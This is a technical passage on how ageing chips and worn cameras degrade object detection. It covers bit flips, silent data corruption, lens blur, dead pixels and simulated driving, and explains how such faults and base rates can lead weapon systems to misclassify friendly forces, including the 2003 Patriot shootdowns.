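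The harm a wrong bit does depends on its position. Software often stores a weight as a 32-bit floating-point number, with one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. For ordinary numbers, the value is

±(1 + *f*) × 2^(*E* − 127),

where *f* is the fraction and *E* the number in the exponent bits. For a weight of 0.5, *f* is 0 and *E* is 126, or 01111110 in binary. A single flip has these effects:

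| Bit that flips | New value of the weight |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 2.7 × 10^−20 |
| Highest exponent bit | 1.7 × 10^38 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |

Flipping the highest exponent bit of a weight of 0.5 raises its stored exponent *E* from 126 to 254, so the weight becomes 2^127 and far outweighs every other term in the sum. The same flip in a weight of 2, whose *E* is 128, turns it into 0, which is usually much less harmful. In *TreeFI*, Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026) found that this flip hardly affected vision networks' accuracy for some stored values and sharply reduced it for others, though the highest exponent bit was among the most failure-prone overall.

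Many vision chips store weights as 8-bit integers instead. Each weight is an integer from −128 to 127, multiplied by a fixed scale. If the scale is 0.01, a weight of 0.5 is stored as 50, or 00110010 in binary. Flipping the lowest bit gives 0.51, a larger change than in the floating-point version. Flipping the highest bit gives −78, or −0.78, which is the largest change a single flip can make. The weight still stays between −1.28 and 1.27, because eight bits cannot represent an integer outside the range. This limit applies only to the stored weights. The chip adds up the products in wider registers, often of 32 bits, where a wrong high bit can still cause an enormous error.

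### Fault injection in vision networks

To measure how often such errors change the answer, researchers inject faults and compare the output with that of a healthy run. Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues (2026) did this in *ENFOR-SA* with ten 8-bit vision models and 640 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. They simulated the part of an AI chip that multiplies and adds, an 8 × 8 grid of small calculating units, and briefly flipped single bits in its registers, 500 times for every layer and picture. For comparison, they also flipped bits directly in the software, without simulating the chip. The table gives the share of faults that changed the model's first-choice label.

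| Model | Weights (millions) | Flips in software | Flips in simulated chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 3.5 | 2.67% | 1.00% |
| DeiT-T | 5.0 | 9.95% | 0.91% |
| ResNet50 | 25.6 | 0.97% | 0.34% |
| ResNeXt32 | 88.8 | 0.60% | 0.11% |
| Mean of all ten | | 2.98% | 0.55% |

The software figures are on average 5.3 times as high because they leave out faults that the hardware masks, such as a wrong weight that the chip multiplies by zero. Studies that inject faults only in software therefore probably exaggerate the danger of brief faults.

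The lower figures also have limits. They are shares of faults, not of pictures or hours of operation, and they cover only the calculating grid, not the memory. All ten models are classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture. An object detector can fail in more ways because it also has to locate each object.

Larger models mostly did better in Tonetto and colleagues' experiment. *Zero Memory Overhead Approach for Protecting Vision Transformer Parameters* (2025) found the opposite when it flipped bits in the weights of vision transformers, a newer type of network. The results may differ because Tonetto's team injected one fault at a time, whereas the transformer experiments used a fixed error rate, so larger models received more flips.

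Wear is more likely to cause permanent faults than brief ones. *Late Breaking Result* (2025) describes 210 fault injections into an 8-bit accelerator running ResNet-18, a common image classifier. The faults made the chip's multipliers produce fixed wrong values. Accuracy fell as more multipliers were affected, whichever wrong value they produced, and some multipliers affected accuracy more than others.

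Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed picture of permanent damage in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*. They simulated the logic gates of a data-centre GPU, a processor that does many calculations in parallel, and made single points in the logic stick at 0 or 1. Of about 600 million wrong values in the output, 51% were zeros and 48% were other ordinary numbers. Only 1% were infinities or "not a number" values, which software can easily recognise. Among the wrong values with flipped bits, fewer than 40% differed from the correct value in just one bit, and the highest bits flipped least often.

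A jump from 0.5 to 10^38 is therefore a poor model of worn logic, as are experiments that flip one random bit at a time. A single permanent fault can do far more damage than a single flip. Faults in the control circuits, which assign work to the rest of the chip, often corrupted 20% to 75% of one processor core's output. In many vision networks a zero means that a feature is absent, so such faults might hide objects more often than they create false ones. This is a guess, because Tung and colleagues ran arithmetic programs on the simulated GPU, not a vision model.

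### Silent corruption in data centres

Computing companies use the term silent data corruption for wrong results that a faulty chip produces without raising an error. Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes an early case in which a processor sometimes calculated the size of a non-empty file as 0. The software skipped these files, so they were missing from the database.

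Two large operators have since published similar rates. Meta (2025) reports about one silent fault per thousand devices, compared with a historical figure of one per million for bits flipped by radiation. At Google, Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* that about 1,000 chips per million cause silent corruption, with a range of 318 to 1,857 across 11 hardware platforms. The median faulty processor produced 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or one every 51 days. For AI accelerators training models, the median was about one every 45 days.

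Meta's figures for training its Llama 3.1 language model, summarised by Lockwood, allow a rough check. The run used about 16,000 GPUs for 54 days, and silent corruption caused six of its 419 unplanned interruptions. If one GPU in a thousand were faulty and behaved like Google's median accelerator, the run would have produced about 19 wrong outputs. The two figures are of the same order of magnitude, and the six include only the cases that somebody noticed. The true rate is unknowable in principle, as a post on Computer Architecture Today points out.

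These rates are a weak guide to an old vehicle or weapon, mainly because they do not measure the effects of old age. Mitra and colleagues blame manufacturing defects that factory tests missed, some of which cause errors only after a period of use. They usually see these failures long before the end of a chip's expected life. Meta does mention devices that fail their checks only after months and calls this "wear out", but car chips have to last 15 years or more. According to Babu and colleagues, the likelihood of failure rises significantly after seven to ten years of operation.

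A data centre keeps its chips cool and runs them almost constantly. A private car spends most of its life parked but exposes its chips to heat, cold and vibration, and a munition may spend years in storage without running at all. It is not obvious which has the highest error rate. Car chips often have built-in checks that a data-centre GPU lacks.

Data-centre operators also have better ways to find bad chips. On one Google platform, tests before deployment found only 12% of the defective machines. Later tests found 29%, an automatic search for suspicious events found 49%, and checks in users' software found the remaining 10%. Meta runs one set of tests on all its servers every 45 to 60 days. A single vehicle can't be compared with thousands of similar machines in this way, so a chip that a data centre would remove within weeks might stay in service.

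### Defences and their costs

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits alongside the data. A common scheme adds eight check bits to every 64 data bits, which takes 12.5% more memory, and can correct one wrong bit or detect two. This works well for occasional flips, but if one bit in a group is already stuck at the wrong value and radiation flips another, the memory can only report the error, not repair it. Error correction also doesn't catch wrong calculations. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics* notes that it leaves some parts of the hardware unprotected, and Tung and colleagues produced their silent errors in a simulated GPU whose memory had error correction.

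Duplicate processors can catch many of these wrong calculations. Two processors do the same work and a circuit compares the results, which takes roughly twice the hardware and energy. A mismatch shows that something is wrong but not which processor is at fault. With three processors, the system can use the majority result and carry on, but this takes three times the hardware and energy. *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI* (2025) proposes a less resource-intensive version that keeps three copies of only the most critical weights. Duplication cannot help with a scratched lens, because all the processors receive the same bad picture and produce the same wrong answer.

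Activation limits take much less computation. An activation is a number that one layer of the network passes to the next. If healthy activations in a layer never exceed 6, the software can replace anything larger with 6, which stops a value of 10^38 from spreading. But a limit cannot detect a wrong number within the normal range, and the results of Tung and colleagues suggest that most errors from worn logic are zeros or other ordinary numbers. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption* reports that a suitable limit reduced the damage in training experiments but did not prevent "not a number" errors, and that it sometimes made training worse on healthy hardware.

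The usual defence against slow transistors is a larger guardband, which makes the chip run slower or use more power from its first day. Age-adjusted voltage postpones this penalty. Sensors on the chip measure the delay, and the chip raises its voltage when the slowest path no longer fits into the clock period. But a higher voltage also speeds up ageing. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated ten years of these adjustments, in steps of 0.01 volts, in *Aging Aware Adaptive Voltage Scaling for Reliable and Efficient AI Accelerators*. The voltage rose from 0.90 to 1.02 volts, and the threshold voltage of one type of transistor shifted by 105 millivolts, compared with 73 millivolts at a constant 0.90 volts.

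Xie and colleagues propose tolerating some late signals instead of raising the voltage each time. When they allowed an accuracy loss of up to 0.5%, six of the nine parts of the language model they tested needed no voltage increase in ten years, and average power fell by 14%. The savings could differ for a vision model. An average loss of 0.5% is also a questionable safety limit for a weapon, because the errors might be concentrated on one kind of object.

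Training can also make a network more tolerant of errors. Sarmadi and colleagues added random noise to the activations of a digit recogniser during training. At 0.8 volts and an ageing level of 45%, it was around 52% more accurate than the original. Adding noise to the training updates instead also helped on aged chips, but it reduced accuracy on new ones. Combining the two kinds of noise did not work.

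Babu and colleagues note that the sensors used to measure a chip's age can themselves degrade and give false readings, which weakens any method that relies on them. They suggest combining several kinds of sensor, which adds cost but makes it less likely that one worn sensor will mislead the whole system.

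## How much does sensor wear reduce detection accuracy?

In simulations, strong blur has cut the accuracy of object detectors by almost half, while detectors trained on blurred pictures lost less than 2%. Most of the loss from blur comes from objects that the detector misses. Dead pixels do little harm at the densities that ageing is likely to produce. Nearly all of these figures come from pictures that researchers damaged by computer, not from old cameras.

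### Average precision

Most experiments score detectors by average precision (AP). A reported box counts as correct if it has the right label and overlaps the object's true box sufficiently. Overlap here means the area the two boxes share, divided by the area they cover together. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. A lower confidence threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision, so the score combines the two over all thresholds. On KITTI, a collection of street pictures from Karlsruhe, it is

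AP = (1/40) × Σ *p*(*r*).

The sum runs over 40 evenly spaced levels of recall *r*, and *p*(*r*) is the highest precision the detector reaches at that recall or above. A car's box needs at least 70% overlap to count as a correct detection. Many other tests use mean average precision (mAP), which averages over object types and usually over overlap requirements from 50% to 95%.

Detectors with very different faults can have the same average precision (AP). Suppose a set of images contains 100 cars. A detector that finds 80 of them and reports nothing else has a precision of 1 up to a recall of 0.8 and 0 beyond it, so its AP is 0.8. A detector that finds all 100 but also reports 25 cars that do not exist, evenly mixed among the real ones, has a precision of about 0.8 throughout, so its AP is also about 0.8.

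AP also depends only on the order of the confidence scores. If a hazy lens lowered every score by 0.3, AP would not change, but a system with a fixed threshold of 0.6 would lose every detection that had scored between 0.6 and 0.9. Published AP losses may therefore understate how many objects a deployed system would miss.

### Defocus and lens errors

*Estimating the effect of age-induced defocus on object detection performance of automotive cameras* (Pandey, Kühn and colleagues, 2025) describes defocus from age or temperature changes as one of the main causes of worse pictures from car cameras. It compares several pre-trained detectors to study how defocus affects safety-critical detection. This design is realistic because a detector in service has normally been trained on sharp pictures, and nobody retrains it as its camera slowly goes out of focus.

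Müller, Braun and Keuper (2025), in *Examining the Impact of Optical Aberrations to Image Classification and Object Detection*, measured how several kinds of lens blur affect object detectors. No real lens focuses light to a perfect point, and the shape of the smudge it makes instead depends on the lens error. Defocus makes a round smudge, while astigmatism and coma smear the light in particular directions. The researchers calculated these smudges and applied them at five strengths to MSCOCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. On average, the mean average precision (mAP) of eight detectors fell from 46.8 to 25.7. Faster R-CNN, an older design, lost 56% of its score, and DINO, the most accurate of the eight, lost 36%.

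These blurs were deliberately strong, to test the limits of recognition. In a milder experiment, the same researchers calculated the blur of 100 real photographic lens designs, chosen evenly by quality from a database of 718. The average mAP fell from 47.0 to 38.6. It was 40.9 with the blur from the centre of the lens and 35.7 with the blur from near the edge, so accuracy also depends on where an object is in the picture. Better lenses scored higher, with a correlation above 0.8. The calculations assumed lenses in perfect condition, so the loss of 8.4 points reflects differences in design and does not measure the effect of ageing.

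Jakab, Herrera Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *SOLAS 1.1*, come closer to simulating the loss of focus that heat and creeping solder can cause inside a camera. Their method builds on the earlier *SOLAS* (2025) and traces light through a model of a wide-angle lens to calculate the image at different focus positions. They blurred the test images of four driving datasets at nine settings, up to 100 micrometres from the best focus in either direction. The detector Align DETR scored highest with a well-focused camera and remained robust up to 20 micrometres. At 100 micrometres, YOLOv11x beat it by 1.5% to 12.2%, so the best detector for a well-focused camera may not be the best for a badly defocused one. The settings represent manufacturing differences between new cameras, but ageing could push a camera that was already near the limit beyond it.

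### The Virtual KITTI result

*SS-SFR* (Jakab, Braun and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict these findings. It blurred 2,126 computer-generated street images from the Virtual KITTI dataset and measured sharpness by how fine a pattern can be before its contrast falls to half. Sharpness fell from 0.245 to 0.119 cycles per pixel, yet the mAP of three detectors declined by only 0.58%, 1.45% and 1.93%. The true loss of sharpness was probably greater, because the strongest filter, a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 3 pixels, can in theory leave no more than 0.062 cycles per pixel, about a quarter of the original value.

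Jakab and colleagues trained each detector on pictures with the same blur as its test pictures, which is the main explanation for their result. The experiment shows that a blurred picture still contains enough information to find a car, but not that a detector trained on sharp pictures will find it. Their suggestion that an out-of-focus camera may not significantly affect detection therefore goes too far for a camera that loses focus after training.

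The test set was also small, at about 213 pictures. Faster R-CNN's score for small objects rose from 51.28 to 56.09 under the strongest blur, more likely by chance than because blur helped.

### Why the studies disagree

Training is only one of several differences between the studies. Another is the size of the objects. In *Analysis of the Impact of Lens Blur on Safety-Critical Automotive Object Detection*, Molloy, Müller and colleagues (2024) tested six detectors on pictures of pedestrians and cars at distances up to 100 metres, and found that blur affected the smaller objects disproportionately. In an eight-megapixel picture that covers 60 degrees, a person half a metre wide fills about 90 pixels at 20 metres but only 18 at 100 metres. If the sensor of an f/2 camera with 2.1-micrometre pixels shifts by 20 micrometres, each point of light spreads over about five pixels, which is a twentieth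 of the nearer person's width and more than a quarter of the farther person's. A test with mostly large, close objects will therefore understate how much the same defocus harms detection of small, distant ones.

Molloy and colleagues used raw images, whereas most other researchers blur processed ones. In a real camera, the lens blurs the light before the sensor adds noise and the image signal processor sharpens the result. Sharpening can restore some contrast, but it also amplifies noise. Müller and colleagues left out sensor noise and sharpening for simplicity, so the net effect on their figures is uncertain.

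Many real lenses have field curvature, which means that the sharpest image forms on a curved surface while the sensor is flat. If the sensor moves, the edges of the picture may become sharper as the centre blurs. *Surround-View Fisheye Optics in Computer Vision and Simulation* (2024), a survey, cites a simulated lens that reduced AP on the BDD100K driving pictures from 61% to between 54% and 55%, but also tests of six models in which a slight defocus raised the score in most cases. The improvement may occur because a small shift of focus can partly cancel another lens error.

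Sharpness alone is a poor guide to accuracy, because the model and the images also affect the result. Jakab, Herrera Vázquez and colleagues (2026), in *Optical Simulation & Image Quality for Automotive Semantic Segmentation*, tested networks that label every pixel as road, car, person and so on. Segformer lost 0.37% of its score on one dataset when sharpness fell by 20.5%, but 37.42% on Virtual KITTI 2.0 when sharpness fell by 44.66%. Another, PIDNet, lost only 8.55% on fisheye images whose sharpness had fallen by more than half. These scores measure how well the labelled areas match the true ones, and are not directly comparable with a detector's mAP.

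### Missed objects, wrong labels and false objects

Müller and colleagues break down the loss by type of error. The table gives averages for their eight detectors under the deliberately strong blurs. Each figure is how many mAP points (at 50% overlap) a detector would gain from correcting all errors of that type and no others.

| Type of error | Clean pictures | Blurred pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Object not reported | 6.0 | 14.4 |
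| Object found but wrongly labelled | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| Right label but badly placed box | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Object reported where none exists | 4.0 | 2.2 |

Missed detections are the largest problem. The figure for wrong labels roughly doubled, and the figure for false objects fell by almost half. Each of these three measures moved in the same direction for all eight detectors. The figures are not counts, so a rise from 6.0 to 14.4 does not mean that a detector misses 2.4 times as many objects. They also cannot be converted into errors per hour of operation.

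Blur reduces false detections, probably because it removes fine detail that a detector might mistake for an object. Scratches, noise and hot pixels add patterns, so they could increase false detections. The AP and mAP scores in most other experiments, including the Virtual KITTI test, cannot show whether this happens, because each score combines all types of error in one figure.

Wrong labels may be a bigger problem when the classes look alike. Müller and colleagues also tested five classifiers on Stanford Cars, where the task is to tell car models apart. Average accuracy fell from 88.0% on clean pictures to 67.3% under the weakest blur and 11.1% under the strongest. On a collection of flower species, the same types of classifier fell from 95.5% to 84.7% under the weakest blur and 39.8% under the strongest. The researchers attribute part of the difference between the two collections to the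 training settings. Even so, telling one army's truck from another's is more like recognising a car model than detecting a vehicle, so ordinary detection scores may underestimate the damage to identification.

### Scratches, dirt, dead pixels and colour

Ceccarelli and Secci analysed how cameras fail and measured how the failures affect detection. They applied 130 variants of simulated damage to KITTI images and ran six car detectors on the altered images. The detectors date from 2020 or earlier. Later studies, such as those on defocus, have tested newer models, but few have covered as many kinds of damage.

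The table shows the AP, in per cent, of three of the detectors. Where the damage had several variants, the figure is the average, with the worst case in brackets. DSGN uses two cameras, only one of which was damaged.

| Simulated damage | FastBox | ResNet50 | DSGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87 | 88 | 90 |
| Scratched or broken lens | 83 (68) | 82 (60) | 89 (87) |
| Dirt | 86 (78) | 86 (78) | 90 (88) |
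| Raindrops | 71 (38) | 67 (21) | 87 (81) |
| Mild colour fringes | 23 | 56 | 58 |
| Strong colour fringes with blur | 1 | 7 | 29 |

Most scratches and dirt did little harm, but the worst scratch lowered ResNet50's score by 28 points. An average over all scratches can therefore understate the harm to a particular camera, which will have the same scratch in every picture. A second, undamaged camera seems to help against scratches, dirt and rain. It did not help much when the damaged camera's picture was far too bright or dark, because the two-camera detectors need both pictures.

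The large losses from colour fringes are harder to apply to ageing because the fringes appear through a processing failure, not ordinary lens wear. A lens bends different colours by different amounts, and the fringes become visible if the image signal processor stops correcting them. Still, the results show that AP for flat boxes can hide a serious error. On the mild version, Disp R-CNN, the other detector with two cameras, still found most of the cars in the picture, and its AP fell only from 90% to 80%. But it could no longer tell where the cars were in three-dimensional space, and its AP for that task fell from 58% to 2%.

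Dead pixels had little effect. With 500 black pixels scattered over the picture, the largest fall in AP was from 88% to 84%. KITTI pictures have roughly 466,000 pixels, so about one in 930 was dead. The earlier estimate for an eight-megapixel car camera after 20 years at high gain was one hot pixel in 33,000, about 35 times less dense. The comparison is not exact, because real hot pixels are bright and spread to their neighbours during colour reconstruction, but the difference in density leaves a wide margin.

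Earlier tests can look more alarming because they used tiny images. *Strategies for Robust Image Classification* (Cavey, Dolan and Stock, 2020) altered between one and five pixels in images from two standard collections. For two of the three kinds of defect tested, accuracy fell steadily as more pixels were altered. But an image in CIFAR-10, one of these collections, has only 1,024 pixels, so one bad pixel there is equivalent in proportion to almost 8,000 in an eight-megapixel camera.

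### Simulated driving

A lower detection score does not necessarily cause an accident, so Ceccarelli and Secci also tested a self-driving program in CARLA, a driving simulator. The program steered using a single camera. It made 150 drives with clean pictures and 150 with each of 17 camera failures, for 2,700 drives and about 80 hours in total. A drive counted as failed if the car hit something or ran out of time.

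The driving program had four collisions with clean pictures, five with a single dead pixel and six with faint banding, but these differences could easily be chance. The worst results came from black pictures, blur, noise, condensation and a broken lens, even though the program had trained on blurred and noisy pictures. Most collisions happened in turns. The program could usually still avoid a vehicle directly in front of it but could no longer plan a correct path round a corner. In a few cases it stopped for another vehicle and never started again.

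The broken lens did more harm in the driving test than one would expect from the detection scores. The driving test used only one picture of a broken lens, which may have been unusually bad. Small errors may also accumulate when the same defect distorts every frame of a drive, an effect that cannot appear in a test on separate pictures.

### Training on simulated damage

If classifiers misread damaged pictures because they are unfamiliar, training on such pictures should help. In *Tolerate Failures of the Visual Camera With Robust Image Classifiers*, Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2023) trained three classifiers to recognise traffic signs, with and without simulated camera damage in the training pictures. The damage covered 13 types of failure in 103 variants. The classifiers trained with it were far more accurate on damaged pictures and also did better on clean ones. On the largest of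 three collections, errors on clean pictures fell from 82 to 0 out of 12,570.

These gains probably overstate how much training would help with an old camera. The test pictures contained the same 103 variants of damage as the training pictures, so the classifiers were never tested on unfamiliar scratches. Each round of training also used about 104 times as many pictures, which may explain some of the improvement on clean pictures.

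The classifiers in that experiment were already old designs, but later researchers have applied the idea to detectors. Müller and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on pictures with various lens errors, which raised its average mAP on blurred pictures from 15.4 to 23.1 with almost no loss on clean ones. At medium strength, the score rose from 13.4 to 21.1 for astigmatism, which was in the training set, but only from 15.5 to 19.1 for a simple disc-shaped blur, which was not. Training on only the strongest blurs sometimes improved results at high strengths but reduced them at low ones. In *SOLAS 1.1*, training Align DETR on defocused pictures recovered the accuracy it had lost to defocus.

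Such training takes relatively few resources and seems worthwhile for any camera that will age unattended. It cannot help a system detect a marking that a scratch completely hides, and it works best when the designers know what damage to expect.

### What a test with aged cameras would need

The main weakness of this evidence is that nearly all the damage is simulated. Researchers took pictures from undamaged cameras, mostly of streets and everyday scenes, and applied one kind of damage at full strength. An old camera might at once have slight haze, a few hot pixels, a small loss of focus and a tilted mount. The severity levels also have no known equivalent in years of service. However, the heat tests described earlier found only small changes in sharpness, so the milder experiments are probably more realistic for car cameras.

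A better test would use cameras of a single model that had spent several years on vehicles or outdoor masts, with records of their temperature, cleaning and repairs. It should include cameras that owners had already replaced, because testing only those still in use would understate the effect of ageing. Because even new cameras differ in focus, the test would also need each old camera's factory measurements, or at least several new cameras for comparison.

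To measure the effect of sensor wear, researchers would mount old and new cameras side by side, record the same scenes as raw files, and swap the cameras' positions to cancel small differences in view. They would have to use the detector and confidence threshold from normal service, without retraining. The results should list missed objects, wrong labels and detections of nonexistent objects separately for each distance.

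Such a test would need a lot of data. Suppose the detector misses 2% of objects with a new camera and 3% with an old one. Each camera would have to record about 3,800 independent objects for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions. A thousand frames of the same parked truck count as little more than one object. For a weapon, the test would also need scenes with military vehicles from both sides, camouflage, smoke and long distances, which ordinary road datasets do not cover.

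## How can friendly people and vehicles come to be classified as threats?

A system can mistake a friend for an enemy in four main ways. It may lose the sign that identifies the friend. Its detector, forced to choose among known classes, may pick a hostile one. An error in position or speed may make a harmless path look like an attack. Finally, the system's rules may treat anything unknown and approaching as hostile. Worn parts can contribute to all four. Official investigations describe cases in which crews shot down friendly aircraft after equipment faults they did not know about, but there seems to be no public case of an ageing sensor leading an autonomous weapon to attack its own side.

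### Lost signs of a friend

Most identification methods look for a sign that a person or vehicle is friendly, such as a painted marking, a uniform or an IFF reply. Enemies rarely identify themselves, so the system infers hostility partly from the absence of a friendly sign. If its equipment fails to detect a sign that is present, the system may classify a friendly person or vehicle as a threat.

A marking is much smaller than the vehicle that carries it, so blur removes the marking first. In the earlier example of an eight-megapixel car camera, a half-metre marking on a truck 500 metres away is less than four pixels wide. A 20-micrometre focus shift, which spreads each point of light over about five pixels, would wipe out the marking but leave the truck recognisable as a vehicle. An armband 10 centimetres wide appears just as small at 100 metres.

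An identification friend or foe (IFF) reply doesn't depend on a lens, but it needs working equipment at both ends. The friend's transponder may be broken, the receiver may miss the reply, or someone may have loaded the wrong codes. In each case the system receives no answer, just as it would from an enemy. Suppose 99% of friends reply and no enemy does. An enemy is then 100 times as likely as a friend to be silent. If ageing equipment misses half of the replies, an enemy is only about twice as likely to be silent, and a rule that still treats silence as strong evidence of an enemy gives it far too much weight.

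### A choice among known classes

Many classifiers turn the evidence for each class into a score with the formula

*pᵢ* = e^*zᵢ* / Σ e^*zⱼ*,

where *zᵢ* is the evidence the network has found for class *i*, and the sum runs over all classes. The scores always add up to 1, so if the evidence for one class disappears, the scores of the others rise.

Suppose the classes are "friendly truck", "enemy armoured vehicle" and "background", with evidence values of 2, 1 and 0, which give scores of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a scratch hides the friendly truck's features and its evidence value falls to 0, the scores become 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. The enemy vehicle's score has more than doubled, although the evidence for it has not increased. Some detectors score each class separately, and in those the enemy score would stay the same but still become the highest.

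Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a model labels a friendly T-72, a Soviet-designed tank, as hostile with 89% confidence because its training data associates that type of tank with the enemy. This error could happen even with a perfect camera, but a worn one would make it more likely if a painted marking were the only visible difference between friendly and enemy T-72s.

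### False paths

A correctly labelled object can still seem to be in the wrong place. Suppose a camera on a three-metre mast estimates distances on flat ground by measuring how far below the horizon an object appears. A truck 100 metres away is 1.7 degrees below the horizon. If the bracket slips and tilts the camera up by half a degree, but the system still uses the old camera angle, it measures 2.2 degrees and calculates a distance of 77 metres. If the truck were on a public road outside an 80-metre exclusion zone, it would appear to be inside the zone.

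Tracking software averages many measurements, which reduces random errors such as those from a shaking mount, but averaging cannot remove an error that is the same in every frame. Timing errors can also shift an object's calculated position. In 1991, a clock error made a Patriot battery look for an incoming missile in the wrong place. Interference can produce a complete track where there is no object.

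### Unknown and approaching

If a system cannot identify an object, its rules determine what it does next. The crew of a ship under missile attack have good reason to fire at anything unknown that is closing fast, because they may lose the ship if they wait. But an object is "unknown" only because the observer has failed to identify it, and it may be friendly. As sensors wear, the system will fail to identify more friendly people and vehicles, and a rule that was tolerable with new equipment will lead to more attacks on them.

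An uncrewed machine could wait longer before acting on a possible threat, because nobody aboard dies if it waits too long. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes this proposal by Larry Lewis, who wrote a 2019 report on the subject for the Center for Naval Analyses. He suggests that the machine could move closer to check whether the threat is real. Moving closer would also help when the lens is blurred, because markings would appear larger in the image. The argument is weaker for a machine that guards people, because they would share the risk of waiting.

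### Why poor images usually hide objects

Poor image quality alone more often causes a detector to miss objects than to report threats that aren't there, as in the blur tests described earlier. A detector reports a vehicle only if it finds enough of the right features, such as wheels and straight edges, in roughly the right arrangement. Blur and haze weaken these features until the detector reports nothing, and damage is unlikely to create the whole arrangement by chance.

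Friendly vehicles can be at greater risk if the system finds objects with one sensor and identifies them with another. Suppose a radar detects every vehicle and a camera looks for the friendly marking. If the camera is worn, the radar still detects the vehicle, but the camera may miss the marking. If the rule is to attack unless the camera detects a marking, every loss of detail makes an attack on a friendly vehicle more likely.

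Damage that adds patterns, such as streaks or groups of hot pixels, might also make false alarms more common than missed objects. The same might happen if people notice that an old system is missing objects and lower its confidence threshold to compensate.

### Base rates

Even a very accurate system can produce mostly false alarms if friends greatly outnumber enemies. Suppose *F* friends and *E* enemies pass a weapon, which flags a share *q* of the friends and a share *p* of the enemies as threats. The friendly share of all alarms is

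*qF* / (*qF* + *pE*).

With 10,000 friends, 10 enemies and *p* = 99%, the system flags 9.9 enemies on average. If *q* is 0.1%, it also flags 10 friends, so about half of the objects it flags are friendly. If *q* is 1%, it flags 100 friends, and the friendly share rises to about 91%. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with 41,000 coalition flights as friends and the nine Iraqi missiles that Patriot engaged as enemies.

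| False-threat rate | Friendly share of alarms, 10,000 friends and 10 enemies | Friendly share of alarms, 41,000 friends and 9 enemies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9% | 32% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 82% |
| 1% | 91% | 98% |

Wear can change both the share of enemies flagged and the false-threat rate. If a hazy lens reduces the share of enemies flagged from 99% to 80% and the false-threat rate stays at 0.1%, the friendly share of alarms rises from 50% to 56%, even though the system flags no more friends than before. Operators need to know this share to decide whether to trust an alarm. The number of friends in danger depends only on how many friends pass and the false-threat rate.

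These rates are per object. If a system reclassifies each object many times and one wrong result is enough for an attack, a 0.1% chance of error per look becomes a nearly 10% chance of at least one error after 100 independent looks.

A second check can greatly reduce the danger. Suppose one friendly aircraft in 1,000 flies in a way that resembles a missile, and IFF misses the reply of one friend in 100. If the two errors are unrelated, only one friend in 100,000 fails both checks. But if the IFF receiver breaks down, every friend fails the IFF check, and the rate of false threats rises 100-fold to one in 1,000.

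Several checks can also agree and still be wrong. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes commanding a platoon of US Army Rangers in a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts suggested the enemy was approaching, his snipers reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they wounded two Rangers. No autonomous weapon was involved, so it is fair to compare machines with people who also make this mistake.

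### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, counted 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles, or more than 4,000 flights for each engagement. Two aircraft in 41,000 flights is an error rate of about 0.005%. But two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017).

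The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the official British inquiry. Ground crew had successfully tested the encrypted IFF before the engines started, and a British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft logged no fault. But the inquiry found no firm evidence that the Tornado answered any IFF signal during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power supply failure that gave no warning in the cockpit, so the crew had no reason to follow the procedures for a failed IFF.

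As the Tornado began to descend, its flight path matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. These criteria were very broad because they covered many missiles from around the world. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for a missile coming directly towards them, received no IFF reply and had about a minute to decide. They fired in what they believed was self-defence.

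In the Tornado case, the sign that identified the aircraft as friendly was lost, and a rule treated an unidentified, approaching object as hostile. The battery's encrypted IFF equipment worked, but its crew did not have the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's main communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

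This is a rare officially documented case of a silent hardware fault contributing to a mistaken attack. The fault was in the victim's equipment, though, not the attacker's sensors, and the published summary does not attribute it to age. The senior officer who reviewed the inquiry recommended an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure.

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had Patriot units keep their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before firing. According to Hawley, an engineering psychologist who later led the Army's work on operator vigilance, this safeguard failed when radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the units should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available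 launcher fired, and the missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18.

Brookings, citing Lewis's report, gives a different account, in which an operator approved the system's recommendation to fire without independently checking the information. The two accounts differ on the last step, but both start with the system falsely detecting a missile. The F/A-18 incident is therefore an example of a false path, although it was caused by interference, not wear.

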